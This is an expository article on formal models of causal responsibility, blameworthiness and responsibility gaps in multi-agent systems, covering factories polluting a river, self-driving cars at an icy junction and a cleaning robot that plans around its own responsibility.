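Suppose ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, and only one of them has live bullets, but nobody knows which. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. If each marksman thinks there is a one in ten chance that their own rifle has the live bullets, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

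Measuring blame requires choosing which beliefs to use. A doctor gives a patient with high blood pressure a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for such patients, and the patient dies. The doctor's degree of blame is 0 relative to the beliefs the doctor actually had, but high relative to those the doctor would have had after reading the literature and checking the patient's blood pressure.

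Joe's degree of blame also depends on when it is assessed. In another of Chockler and Halpern's examples, Joe sprays insecticide on a cornfield, which raises Glenn's chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%. A cold costs Glenn $300, so before anyone knows whether he will catch one, the spraying costs him $30 on average. Once Glenn is ill, the chance that the spraying made the difference is 1/3, which is Joe's degree of blame and suggests damages of $100.

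### Cost and intention

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, add the cost of acting differently. If Bob could have saved Tom only by dying, people do not normally blame Bob for Tom's death, even though it depended entirely on Bob's choice. Their formula compares what the agent did with an alternative:

```
blameworthiness = δ × (N − extra cost of the alternative) / N
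```

Here δ is how much more likely the harm was after the agent's action than after the alternative. The extra cost is 0 if the alternative cost no more than the action. *N* must be larger than the cost of any available action, and the larger it is, the less cost matters. If there are several alternatives, the agent's blameworthiness is the highest value that any of them gives.

Suppose the nurse in the missed-dose case believed that reading the robot's log would lower the chance of a missed dose by 0.2, and let *N* be 10. On a quiet evening, reading the log might have a cost of 1, so the blameworthiness of not reading it is 0.2 × 9/10, or 0.18. If reading it means leaving someone who has stopped breathing, the cost might be 9, and the blameworthiness falls to 0.02. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that the choice of *N* is somewhat subjective, so two people who agree about the probabilities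 and costs may still assign different amounts of blame.

They define intention separately. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had the action made no difference to that outcome. Someone who diverts a runaway trolley from five people towards one does not intend that one person's death, because they would have diverted it even if that person were going to survive.

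In a harder variant, the side track loops back, and the trolley stops only because it hits the person. Whoever pulls the lever intends the collision but not the death if the model has separate variables for the two, and intends the death if one variable covers both. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner treat causation, blameworthiness and intention as the ingredients of moral responsibility, but do not combine them into a single score.

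### Two factories and one river

Halpern also devised an example about a polluted river that shows how the definitions differ. In a version that Jiang and Naumov use in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, 15 kilograms of a pollutant are enough to kill the fish. Factories A and B each dump 20 kilograms, and the fish die.

If we hold B's action fixed, the fish would have died whatever A did, and vice versa. By this simple test, neither factory is responsible. Chockler and Halpern give each a degree of responsibility of 1/2, because the outcome would depend on either factory if the other had not polluted.

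Jiang and Naumov use a stricter test. An agent is responsible for a harm only if it had a strategy that would have prevented the harm "no matter what the other agents do". Neither factory had such a strategy, because the other could still have killed the fish.

The simple test and the strict one agree here, but not if B holds back and only A pollutes:

| What happened | Other's action held fixed | Chockler and Halpern's degree | Strict test, if both choose at once |
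|---|---|---|---|
| Either load is enough, and both pollute | Neither is responsible | 1/2 each | Neither is responsible |
| Either load is enough, and only A pollutes | A is responsible | A has 1, B has 0 | Neither is responsible |
| Both loads are needed, and both pollute | Both are responsible | 1 each | Both are responsible |

The result in the middle row is hard to accept. A killed the fish alone, but it is not responsible under the strict test because B might have killed them anyway. The test is better at identifying which agents had control over the outcome than which did wrong.

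Unequal loads raise another difficulty. In *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015), Halpern supposes that A dumps 100 kilograms and B dumps 60, when 80 are enough to kill the fish. Under the older definitions of a cause, B's degree of responsibility depends on what A could have dumped but did not. If A could have dumped only 100 kilograms or nothing, B's load could never have mattered, so B's degree is 0. If A could also have dumped 50, B's load would have been decisive in that case, so B's degree is 1/2.

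Halpern's modified definition avoids this by letting a researcher hold other variables fixed only at their actual values, so B is not a cause in either case. But in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014), he sees an advantage in verdicts that depend on the model, because people can then argue about which model describes the world better.

Chockler and Halpern suggest weighting the variables when contributions differ in size. An agent's degree of responsibility is its own weight divided by the sum of that weight and the smallest total weight of other changes needed to make the outcome depend on that agent. If 50 kilograms were enough to kill the fish, A would have a degree of 100/160, or 0.625, and B would have 0.375.

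Chockler and Halpern's own example does not show the benefit of weights. One person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on a porch and another dumps 100, and the porch collapses because it can bear only 999. They say that each person has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. But the porch would have held if either load had been missing, so by their definition each person's degree is 1, with or without weights.

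### Blaming the group

Jiang and Naumov define the responsibility gap as the set of combinations of actions that cause the harm without making any agent responsible under the strict test. If the two factories each have a lethal load and choose at the same time, every combination that kills the fish is in the gap.

One remedy is to hold a group responsible. The usual rule selects the smallest group that could have prevented the harm by acting together, which here is both factories. This closes the gap, but each factory can still blame the other.

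Blameworthiness also depends on how easily the group could have coordinated. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) describes 100 fishermen on a lake whose fish will die out if at least ten of them overfish. Each fisherman correctly expects at least ten others to overfish, so he overfishes too. Each one's individual blameworthiness is close to 0, because none of them expected to make a difference.

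Friedenberg and Halpern instead calculate how much the group could have lowered the risk and how hard it would have been to coordinate. A group of fishermen is very blameworthy if they could easily have agreed on a limit, but hardly blameworthy if no two of them speak the same language. Friedenberg and Halpern then divide the group's blame with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a total among the people who produced it together.

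### Taking turns

Another remedy is to make the agents act in turn, with each knowing what the earlier ones did. If A goes first and does not pollute, B can save the fish, so B is responsible if it pollutes. Traffic rules about which driver must give way work similarly.

Taking turns does not help if A pollutes, because the fish then die whatever B does, and A could not have guaranteed their survival when it chose. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) gives a real example of this. In many American states, a prisoner on death row receives clemency only if a board supports it and the governor then grants it. If the board refuses and the prisoner later proves to have been innocent, then by the strict test neither is responsible for the execution, because the governor could not overrule the board and the board could not have made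 the governor grant clemency.

Higher-order responsibility is meant to cover harms for which nobody is responsible in the ordinary, first-order sense. An agent is second-order responsible for such a harm if it could have ensured that either the harm did not occur or somebody was first-order responsible for it. The board is second-order responsible for the execution, because if it had supported clemency, the governor would have been responsible for refusing.

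If nobody is second-order responsible either, someone may be third-order responsible, and so on. Suppose factories A, B and C choose in that order, and each has a lethal load:

| First factory to pollute | What it could have guaranteed by holding back | Its responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| C | The fish live | First-order |
| B | If the fish die, C is first-order responsible | Second-order |
| A | If the fish die, B or C is responsible, at first or second order | Third-order |

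In this example, higher-order responsibility always falls on the first factory to pollute, which is more useful than blaming a group. If B pollutes first, then C, and A does not pollute, B and C share the blame under the group rule, but only B has higher-order responsibility. This may seem lenient to C, which added its pollutant to a river that B had already poisoned.

Jiang and Naumov prove that if *n* agents each act once in turn, and some combination of their actions avoids the harm, someone is always responsible at order *n* or lower. Shi (2023), in *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games*, had already shown that someone is always responsible at some order in a more general setting, where an agent can act several times. For ten agents with two options each, Shi's result guarantees a responsible agent only by order 1,023, while Jiang and Naumov's result guarantees one by order 10.

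Shi also considered agents who *see to* an outcome, which roughly means that their action made it inevitable. Each factory with a lethal load does this when it pollutes. Shi found that some gaps remain even if an agent can be responsible either for seeing to a harm or for failing to prevent a harm it could have prevented.

A law can also close a responsibility gap. *A Graph-Theoretical Perspective on Law Design for Multiagent Systems* (Shi and Naumov, 2025) describes three factories that must each dump waste once every three days. The fish die only if all three choose the same day, which no factory can prevent alone. A law would need three bans to prevent this, such as barring factory A from dumping on day one, B on day two and C on day three.

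Banning A from dumping on day one is enough to ensure that someone is responsible. If all three factories dump on day one, A has broken the law. If they all dump on another day, B and C are both responsible, because either could safely have used day one. Shi and Naumov prove that finding the smallest law of either kind is NP-hard, like finding the highest coherence score. However, an existing algorithm can find an approximate solution efficiently.

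### How hard gaps are to find

Checking a large system for gaps is difficult because the condition to check alternates between "for every" and "there is". For every combination of actions that causes harm, there must be an agent with an alternative that prevents the harm for every choice the later agents could make.

Jiang and Naumov prove that checking whether first-order responsibility closes the gap is Π₃-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem with three alternating quantifiers ("for all", "there exists", "for all"). Each higher order of responsibility adds two more quantifiers, so deciding whether responsibility up to order *d* closes the gap is Π₂*d*₊₁-complete. A fast general method would exist only if P equals NP, which few computer scientists expect.

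Diffusion is the opposite of a gap. It occurs when more than one agent is responsible and each can blame another. In one of Jiang and Naumov's examples of a gap, Ann, Bob and Charles enter a salsa competition. The team must present a woman and a man in the same colour, and each dancer has a red, a white and a blue costume. They choose without consulting one another, end up in three different colours, and are disqualified. There is a gap because none of them could have guaranteed a match.

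If they choose in the order Ann, Bob, Charles, both men can match Ann's colour, and both are responsible if neither does. If the men choose first, only Ann is responsible, because she can match either of them. Having the men choose first therefore avoids both the responsibility gap and the diffusion of responsibility.

Checking for diffusion is Π₂-complete, one level easier than checking for gaps. Surprisingly, checking that a system has neither is also only Π₂-complete.

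### Two agents who could each have stopped it

Diffusion of responsibility can also be useful. In *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, Mohsen and Naumov (2026) want at least *k* agents to be responsible for every harmful outcome, because each of them could then have prevented it, and they call this peer *k*-oversight. If *k* is 2, a malfunctioning agent cannot cause harm as long as the other works correctly.

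In one example, six factories discharge waste in turn. Each can reach two of three lakes, and the fish in a lake die only if all four factories that can reach it discharge into it. A single AI agent that controls all six factories would be responsible for any deaths, but nothing would stop that agent if it failed.

Suppose instead that one agent controls the first three factories and another controls the last three. If either agent puts one load in each lake, the other can add at most two more to any lake, so no lake receives four loads. Either agent alone can therefore save the fish, and both are responsible if the fish die.

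Mohsen and Naumov prove that whenever some division of control achieves *k*-oversight, a division among just *k* agents can achieve it too. They also give a fast algorithm that finds such a division or shows that none exists. This is compatible with the earlier hardness results because those concern systems described by a compact formula, whereas the algorithm starts from a complete map of the possible decisions, whose size can grow exponentially with the number of agents.

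The definition of *k*-oversight does not specify who should answer for an AI agent that is responsible in this sense. Jiang and Naumov suggest that, for now, the agent's legal and moral responsibility should probably pass to its owners and manufacturers. None of these definitions includes duties, so an agent can be responsible for a harm it had no obligation to prevent.

### Committees without a culprit

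Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees studied responsibility gaps, which they call voids, in committees that judge an option by several criteria. Suppose three managers of a nursing home assess a robot for safety, reliability and privacy. Each thinks it fails on only one criterion, and each names a different one. On every criterion, two of the three managers approve, so the home buys a robot that each manager would have rejected.

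A single manager can almost never guarantee the result of such a vote, so the strict test would nearly always leave a responsibility gap. As Jiang and Naumov explain, Braham and van Hees use a weaker condition, under which members may be responsible if they did not take the action most likely to prevent the outcome.

Even so, Braham and van Hees proved that a committee of this kind can avoid both voids and what they call fragmentation only if one member dictates the decision. Fragmentation means that different people are responsible for different aspects of an outcome, such as one manager for the robot's safety and another for its effect on privacy. This seems a minor drawback compared with having a dictator, although someone harmed by the robot might still find that nobody is responsible for the decision to buy it.

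Jiang and Naumov point out that such results cover only particular kinds of decision-making, and that many other arrangements avoid gaps without a dictator.

### Frankfurt's objection

Jiang and Naumov base the strict test on the principle that people are morally responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise. The principle comes from a 1969 paper by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who set it out in order to argue against it.

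In a version of Frankfurt's example that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss, Black wants Jones to kill Smith. Black waits to see whether Jones will poison Smith's drink, and is ready to persuade Jones to shoot Smith if he doesn't. Jones poisons the drink without help from Black. Jones could not have avoided causing Smith's death, yet most people would hold Jones responsible for it.

Some defenders of the principle reply that Jones is responsible for something more specific than Smith's death, namely killing Smith without being persuaded, and Jones could have avoided that. By the same reasoning, a factory would be responsible for dumping its waste even when it could not have saved the fish. But this doesn't settle who is responsible for the dead fish, which is what people usually want to know.

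Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner answer that the poisoning is a cause of Smith's death, because Smith would have lived without the poison if we hold fixed that Black did not step in. Jones's blameworthiness depends on the chance that Black would have succeeded. It is 0.1 if that chance was 90%, ignoring costs. In many versions of the story, Jones does not know about Black, so Jones's blameworthiness would be 1 relative to Jones's beliefs.

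If Black was certain to succeed, and we use that fact instead of Jones's beliefs, the figure is 0, even though Jones killed Smith on purpose. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find this reasonable. They compare it with an election in which Jones votes for a candidate whom the army will install even if the vote goes the other way, and point out that nobody can be certain the army would succeed. That is a fair point about real cases, but Frankfurt's objection assumes the outcome is certain, and many people would still blame Jones for the poisoning in that case.

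Another reply uses higher-order responsibility. If Black's persuasion always works, the story has the same structure as two factories taking turns, with Jones choosing first and Black second. Jones is not responsible by the strict test, because Black might have had Smith killed anyway. But Jones is second-order responsible, because Jones could have ensured, by doing nothing, that Black would be responsible if Smith died. The reply works only because Black has a choice. If a machine would certainly kill Smith if Jones did not, no combination of choices would save Smith, and Jiang and Naumov's guarantee that somebody is responsible would not apply.

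## Two cars at an icy junction: responsibility under chance

In the factory examples, the factories' choices determine whether the fish die, but on an icy road, drivers' choices may determine only how likely a crash is. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) defines responsibility for cases like this.

In the example, two self-driving cars approach a junction in the snow, one from the east and one from the south. Each can brake or keep going. Braking fails with probability 0.2 for car 1 and 0.6 for car 2, and the cars crash unless at least one stops. Neither brakes, so they crash.

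Mu and Najib model the junction as a concurrent stochastic game whose states are approaching, crashed and safely past. In each state, all the agents choose their actions at the same time, and the combined actions determine the probability of each next state. If both cars brake, for example, they crash with probability 0.2 × 0.6, or 0.12. A strategy gives the probability of each action in each state, such as a 70% chance of braking, regardless of what happened earlier.

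### Who was necessary?

Mu and Najib begin with a yes-or-no test. An agent is responsible for an outcome if it belongs to a group whose strategies guarantee the outcome, whatever agents outside the group do, and the rest of the group could not guarantee it alone. This adapts the test that Porter and colleagues use for causes.

If neither car ever brakes, a crash is guaranteed. Car 1's strategy alone does not guarantee a crash, because car 2 could brake and stop, so car 2 is a necessary part of the group. The same reasoning applies to car 1, so both cars are responsible.

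The test only works when the outcome is certain. Suppose car 1 brakes but skids into car 2, which never brakes. There was an 80% chance that car 1 would stop, so no group guaranteed the crash and, under the test, nobody is responsible. Mu and Najib's numerical measure can still assign responsibility in such cases.

### Dividing the avoidable risk

The measure uses the Shapley value, which averages what an agent adds to each group it could join. Friedenberg and Halpern used it to divide a group's blame, and Mu and Najib use it to divide a probability.

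To work out what a group contributes, they have to assume something about the agents outside it. They assume that those agents do whatever makes the harm least likely:

| Cars that keep to their actual strategy | What the others do | Probability of a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Both brake | 0.12 |
| Car 1 | Car 2 brakes | 0.6 |
| Car 2 | Car 1 brakes | 0.2 |
| Both | | 1 |

The average is easiest to follow by starting with both cars braking and letting them switch to their actual strategies one at a time. There are two possible orders:

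| Order | Added by car 1 | Added by car 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1 switches first | 0.6 − 0.12 = 0.48 | 1 − 0.6 = 0.40 |
| Car 2 switches first | 1 − 0.2 = 0.80 | 0.2 − 0.12 = 0.08 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.24 |

The shares add up to 0.88. The cars could not have avoided the remaining 0.12, because both might have braked and skidded.

Unlike Chockler and Halpern's degrees of responsibility, these shares have a fixed total. In the 11–0 election, each of Mr B's voters would have a share of 1/11 instead of a degree of 1/6. If car 1 brakes and skids, car 2's share is 0.08, which is how much its failure to brake raised the probability of the crash.

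### Better brakes, larger share

Mu and Najib mention a version in which car 2 can always stop, but do not calculate the shares. By their definition, the shares when neither car brakes become 0.4 for car 1 and 0.6 for car 2. If car 1 switches first, it adds no risk because car 2 would still stop, and car 2 then adds the whole risk of 1. If car 2 switches first, it adds 0.2 and car 1 adds the remaining 0.8.

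Car 2 now bears the larger share because its choice made more difference. Its brakes always work, so using them would certainly have prevented the crash, while the other car's poor brakes offered only a chance of preventing it. Mu and Najib cite a 2011 psychology paper, *Blame the Skilled*, for the idea that responsibility depends on capability.

If car 2's brakes never worked, the same reasoning would give it a share of 0 and car 1 a share of 0.8. Most people would blame whoever sent car 2 out onto the ice, but the game starts at the junction and so leaves that decision out. An analyst could add the owner as another agent with an earlier choice, but would then have to decide how far back to go.

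### Which fairness properties hold

Mu and Najib prove that their shares have three standard properties of the Shapley value:

- **Efficiency:** the shares add up to the avoidable risk, which is the actual risk minus the lowest risk the agents could have achieved together.
- **Symmetry:** two agents that make the same difference to every group have equal shares.
- **Null player:** an agent that makes no difference to any group has a share of 0. A car that always brakes is an example, because it is already doing what makes a crash least likely.

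They also claim that if one outcome implies another, an agent's responsibility for the broader outcome is at least as great, provided the broader outcome is avoidable. This is not always true. Suppose factories A and B both pollute a river. By Mu and Najib's definition, A's responsibility for the outcome "A pollutes the river" is 1, but its responsibility for "somebody pollutes the river" is 1/2, because it shares responsibility for that outcome with B.

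The lower figure is sensible, so the problem is in the theorem, not the definition. The proof assumes that if every group's risk goes up, every agent's Shapley value goes up too. But an agent's value depends on the differences between groups' risks, which can shrink as the risks rise. Mu and Najib's results on adding up responsibility for separate outcomes rely on the same assumption, but the three fairness properties do not.

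### Making responsibility costly

Mu and Najib also consider how agents would choose if they were penalised for bearing responsibility. Each agent tries to maximise its expected reward minus a penalty, which is its degree of responsibility multiplied by a weight. The agents are in a Nash equilibrium when none of them can do better by changing only its own strategy.

Car 1 earns three points for braking and two for not braking, and loses three in a crash. Car 2 earns one point for braking and three for not braking, and loses one in a crash. With a penalty weight of 10, Mu and Najib report an equilibrium in which car 1 brakes 42% of the time and car 2 brakes 62.5% of the time. The cars would then crash half the time. Without the penalty, their formulas for expected reward imply that car 1 always brakes and car 2 never does, with a crash risk of 20%. The penalty therefore seems to make the junction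 more dangerous.

But this result comes from mistakes in the example. Its formulas give both cars a responsibility of 0 when neither brakes, although Mu and Najib had earlier calculated 0.64 and 0.24 for the same case. They also give both cars a responsibility of 0 at the reported equilibrium, where half of all encounters end in a crash. The expected rewards are also wrong, and seem to leave out the rewards the cars get when they don't crash.

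If *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the cars' probabilities of choosing to brake, the definition gives:

```
responsibility of car 1 = (1 − x₁) × (0.64 − 0.16 × x₂)
responsibility of car 2 = (1 − x₂) × (0.24 − 0.16 × x₁)
```

With these formulas and the stated points, car 1 always brakes and car 2 never does, both without the penalty and with a penalty weight of 10. Because car 1 brakes, car 2 raises the crash risk by only 0.08 when it keeps going. Its penalty is therefore only 0.8 points, less than the 1.92 points it gains on average by not braking. Car 2 brakes only if the weight is above 24, and the crash risk then falls to 0.12.

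In this example, a car can reduce its share of responsibility only by braking more often, which also makes a crash less likely. A large enough penalty would therefore make the cars drive safely, even if their only goal were to avoid blame.

### When the safer choice earns more blame

Avoiding blame is not always the same as preventing harm. In *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021) studied agents that share a goal and fall short of it. They wanted a method with performance monotonicity, which means that an agent never gets more blame for a strategy that leads to better results if the other agents' strategies stay the same. They show that the Shapley value lacks this property, and prove that no method can combine it with efficiency, symmetry and the null-player property.

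A variation on the junction shows how this can happen. Suppose car 1 can either brake or steer onto the verge, with these crash risks:

| Car 1's action | If car 2 brakes | If car 2 does not brake |
|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Steer onto the verge | 0.3 | 0.4 |

Car 2 does not brake, so steering onto the verge is safer for car 1 than braking. Yet under Mu and Najib's definition, steering doubles car 1's share of responsibility, from 0.05 to 0.10, because the calculation also includes the case where car 2 brakes, in which the verge is the worse choice. A car that only minimised its penalty would therefore brake, even though a crash would be more likely.

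Triantafyllou and colleagues found a similar effect in a simulation where one agent could override another's moves. The overriding agent did best for the team when it had an accurate model of the other agent, but its blame, as measured by the Shapley value, was not lowest in that case.

They compared the Shapley value with several alternatives. One simply blames each agent for the harm it could have prevented by itself. Another, which they devised and named average participation, splits each group's avoidable harm equally among the members who could have made a difference, and then averages over the groups. Applied to the original junction, the methods give:

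| Method | Car 1 | Car 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.88 |
| Harm each could have prevented alone | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.20 |
| Average participation | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.69 |

The second method never penalises an agent for a safer choice, but here it assigns more blame than there was avoidable risk. In another simulation, where nothing could improve unless at least two of the four agents changed their behaviour, it assigned no blame at all. Average participation never assigns more than the total avoidable risk, but it leaves some of that risk unassigned and guarantees only a weaker form of performance monotonicity.

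The best method therefore depends on what it is for. The Shapley value suits an insurer who has to divide a bill. A designer who wants agents to behave safely has reason to prefer a penalty based on what each agent could have prevented alone, at least where one agent's choice can make a difference.

### Checking larger systems

Mu and Najib built their measure into a logic called PATL-SR. An engineer can use it to write statements such as "car 2's responsibility for a crash within two steps is at most 0.3", and a model checker can test whether they hold. Mu and Najib prove that this checking is in PSPACE, so the memory it needs grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the system. Finding equilibria is also in PSPACE when the outcome is reaching or avoiding a particular state.

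This puts the new logic in the same complexity class as rPATL, an existing logic that does not express responsibility. But a problem that needs little memory can still take a very long time to solve. Mu and Najib's algorithm goes through the possible groups of cars one by one. Two cars form four groups, counting the empty one, while 10 cars form 1,024 and 30 form more than a billion. The complexity result does not show that the method could handle busy traffic, and they demonstrate it only on the junction.

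Mu, Najib and Oren's earlier logic, PATL+R, did not divide responsibility. Their *Responsibility-aware Strategic Reasoning in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) distinguishes two kinds. An agent is actively responsible for an avoidable outcome if its actions guaranteed that outcome whatever the others did. It is passively responsible if it could have avoided the outcome while the others acted as they did. At the junction, both cars are passively responsible, but neither is actively responsible, because the other could have braked and stopped.

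PATL+R measures each kind of responsibility as a ratio of probabilities for one agent at a time, so the results need not add up to the avoidable risk. However, it already treated responsibility as a penalty. In one example, two agents can each try to catch a ball. They collide if both try, and the ball falls if neither does. If they minimise only their active responsibility for these two outcomes, one equilibrium is for one agent to catch and the other to hold back, which is also what the team needs.

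Mu and Oren (2026), in *On Quantitative Analysis of Responsibility in Multiagent Systems*, add contributive responsibility, which resembles the yes-or-no test at the junction. They measure responsibility by counting possible sequences of events, by adding up their probabilities, and by using entropy, which reflects how quickly the number of sequences grows over time. These measures gave different results in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where two players each choose to cooperate or defect in every round. Mu and Oren leave the relation between these measures and the Shapley value for future work.

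### What an investigator would have to know

An investigator needs each agent's strategy to calculate the shares, but can see from a crash only what each agent did on that occasion. Triantafyllou and colleagues found that Shapley values calculated from estimated strategies typically blamed agents too much, and that the error grew with the uncertainty. They propose giving each agent the lowest share that fits the evidence, in the spirit of the jurist William Blackstone's view that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Suppose car 2 never brakes, and the investigator estimates from records that car 1 brakes between 40% and 60% of the time. Car 1's share is then between 0.26 and 0.38, so it would receive 0.26. This caution leaves some avoidable risk unassigned.

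The probabilities matter just as much. If car 2's brakes fail 30% of the time rather than 60%, then when neither car brakes, car 1's share of responsibility falls from 0.64 to 0.52 and car 2's rises from 0.24 to 0.42. Car 2's manufacturer would therefore benefit from showing that the car's brakes were unreliable.

The shares also depend on what we assume about agents outside the group. Mu and Najib assume that these agents act to prevent the harm, which sets a demanding standard because it compares the cars with a perfectly coordinated pair. In *MACIE* (2025), a method for explaining group behaviour, these agents follow a baseline strategy instead. If the baseline at the junction were a driver who brakes half the time, the shares would fall to 0.36 and 0.16. *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a safe baseline and divides the risk among individual actions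 rather than among agents.

Even with complete information, an agent's share of responsibility can depend on another agent's malice. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, describe an insider who issues a harmful command only after receiving a message from an innocent agent, so the harm depends on that message. If the message arrives and the harm follows with certainty, Mu and Najib's definition gives the two agents equal shares, because either could have prevented the harm. Du and Chen also require evidence that an agent broke a duty of its own before they call it culpable, so they do not call the innocent agent culpable.

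The shares also depend on the agents' strategies, not their luck. If car 1 brakes and car 2 doesn't, car 2's share is 0.08 whether or not they crash. *Reasoning about group responsibility for exceeding risk threshold in one-shot games* takes this further and holds groups responsible for making a risk unacceptably high, even if no harm follows. That is a reasonable basis for correcting dangerous driving, but courts and insurers usually deal with harm that has already happened.

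Mu and Najib say they are not formalising moral responsibility, though they hope their work can contribute to doing so. Their measure does not account for what the cars knew, whereas *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* defines a strategic kind of responsibility that requires a group to know it could have affected the outcome. The measure also leaves out traffic law, so car 1's share would still be 0.64 if it had right of way. The calculation does not show whether the car's owner, manufacturer or anyone else should answer for that share.

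## A cleaning robot that plans to avoid fault

Mu and Najib let agents consider responsibility before they act by penalising them for their share in one harmful outcome. Most robots must get several things right, and their plans can fail in different ways. Parker, Grandi and Lorini (2024), in *Responsibility in a Multi-Value Strategic Setting*, define responsibility for an agent with many values and use it to choose between plans. Very few other researchers have tried this.

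Their example is Anna, a robot that cleans a shopping centre. Anna has to water the plants, empty the bins, clean the windows, collect litter and sweep the floor. Ben, a customer, may help or get in the way, for instance by standing in front of a bin. Anna therefore cannot always guarantee that everything gets done, but it can choose a plan that minimises its own responsibility for any failure.

### Causing, allowing and contributing

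The work builds on an earlier paper by the same researchers, *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning* (Parker, Grandi and Lorini, 2023), which defines three kinds of responsibility. All three came up at the icy junction. An agent is actively responsible for an avoidable outcome if its plan guaranteed that outcome, and passively responsible if it could have prevented the outcome while the others acted as they did. An agent is contributively responsible if it was a necessary part of a group whose plans guaranteed the outcome.

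If three men push a car off a cliff and two would have been enough, none is actively or passively responsible, but all three are contributively responsible. The same is true of the three robots that each brought a resident an extra tablet. Parker and colleagues prove that at least one agent is contributively responsible for any outcome that was not inevitable, so this definition leaves no responsibility gap.

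An agent might guarantee an outcome without knowing it. Parker and colleagues therefore add a version of active responsibility that requires the agent's plan to guarantee the outcome from every starting situation the agent thinks possible. Passive and contributive responsibility don't need this addition, because the agents in the model regard everything the others could do as possible. Parker and colleagues would have preferred to require that the outcome was reasonably likely, but the model has no probabilities.

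### Looking ahead

These definitions apply after the event, when everyone's actions are known. Before acting, an agent knows only its own plan. It anticipates responsibility for an outcome if it would be responsible in at least one course of events that the plan allows. A program can check this by applying the after-the-event definition to every combination of starting situation and actions by the other agents.

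Anticipating responsibility can help agents work together without communicating. Suppose two robots each stand beside a table, and the task is to lift both tables. A robot that leaves its table alone risks passive responsibility for failure, because the other robot might lift its own. A robot that lifts its table avoids this risk, because if the other does nothing, the first could not have prevented the failure. So if both robots avoid the risk, they lift both tables. Parker and colleagues prove more generally that if every agent follows a plan with no risk of passive responsibility for missing a shared goal, they reach the goal, provided it is achievable.

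Such plans do not always exist. Two robots that meet in a corridor can pass if both keep left or both keep right. Whichever side one robot chooses, the other might choose differently, and the first could then have prevented the collision by switching.

A plan may also avoid responsibility for one outcome but create it for another. In an example from the 2023 paper, two cars at a junction can each move or wait at two successive moments, and they collide if they move at the same time. A car can rule out responsibility for a collision only by waiting both times. But it is then actively responsible for not getting across, and a model that handles one outcome at a time cannot compare the two failures.

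### Values in ranked sets

The 2024 model represents each value as a formula in linear temporal logic, a language for describing how things unfold over time. `F` means "eventually" and `G` means "always", so a designer could write "the plants get watered" as `F watered` and "the robot never hits anyone" as `G not collision`. Each formula is either true or false of a complete course of events.

The formulas are sorted into sets, from most to least important. To compare two courses of events, the program takes the most important set and subtracts the number of violated formulas from the number of satisfied ones. The higher result wins, and the program moves to the next set only if there is a tie. If safety is in a higher set than cleaning, no number of clean windows could make up for hitting a customer. Anna's five tasks are all in one set, so the program counts how many get done.

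### Why two failures may not add up

Suppose Anna does nothing, and the plants stay dry and the bins stay full. What Anna is responsible for depends on what else it could have done:

| Anna's alternatives to doing nothing | What Anna is responsible for |
|---|---|
| Water the plants | The dry plants |
| Water the plants or empty the bins, but not both | Either failure taken singly, but not both together |
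| Water the plants, empty the bins, or do both | Both failures together |

In the middle row, Anna could have prevented either failure but not both. If we added the two failures up, Anna would be as responsible as in the bottom row, where it could have prevented both. Parker and colleagues therefore hold an agent responsible for a set of failures only if a single alternative would have prevented all of them.

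They also rule out selective accusations. Suppose Anna neglected the plants and the bins but cleaned the windows, and the alternative would have reversed all three. The responsibility set must include the clean windows as well as the two failures. The program builds the set by listing everything that is true of what happened but would have been false under the alternative.

### When an accusation fails

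Passive responsibility can be unfair to an agent that had to guess. Suppose Ben will spend the evening in one wing of the shopping centre and stop any work there, and Anna has to choose a wing without knowing where he will be. If Anna picks the wrong one, an accuser can say that it should have picked the other.

Anna has an excuse, because its choice would have turned out better than the alternative if Ben had been in the other wing. Under Parker and colleagues' definition, an accusation succeeds only if the alternative would have been at least as good whatever Ben did. They call responsibility that meets this condition inexcusable passive responsibility.

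This is lenient, since Anna can excuse a plan that nearly always fails by pointing to one strange thing Ben might have done. Parker and colleagues considered a stricter rule, under which the chosen plan must have been able to win by at least as large a margin as it lost. But this rule can go round in circles, as the following numbers of completed tasks show:

| | Ben's first option | Ben's second option | Ben's third option |
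|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Plan 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Plan 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

Plan 1 can beat plan 2 by three tasks and never loses to it by more than two, so Anna would have no excuse for choosing plan 2 over plan 1. For the same reason, Anna would have no excuse for choosing plan 3 over plan 2, or plan 1 over plan 3. Anna would therefore be at fault whichever of the three it chose, so Parker and colleagues kept the lenient rule.

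### Choosing a plan

To compare plans, the program needs to summarise the responsibility each might bring. Parker and colleagues use the worst responsibility set from any single course of events, because pooling everything Anna could be responsible for across all possible evenings can favour the worse plan. In one of their examples, a plan always completes four tasks but misses a different one each time, depending on Ben, so across the possible evenings Anna could be responsible for three different failures. Another plan always completes the same three tasks, so Anna could be responsible for only two. Pooling would favour this second plan, although it completes fewer tasks.

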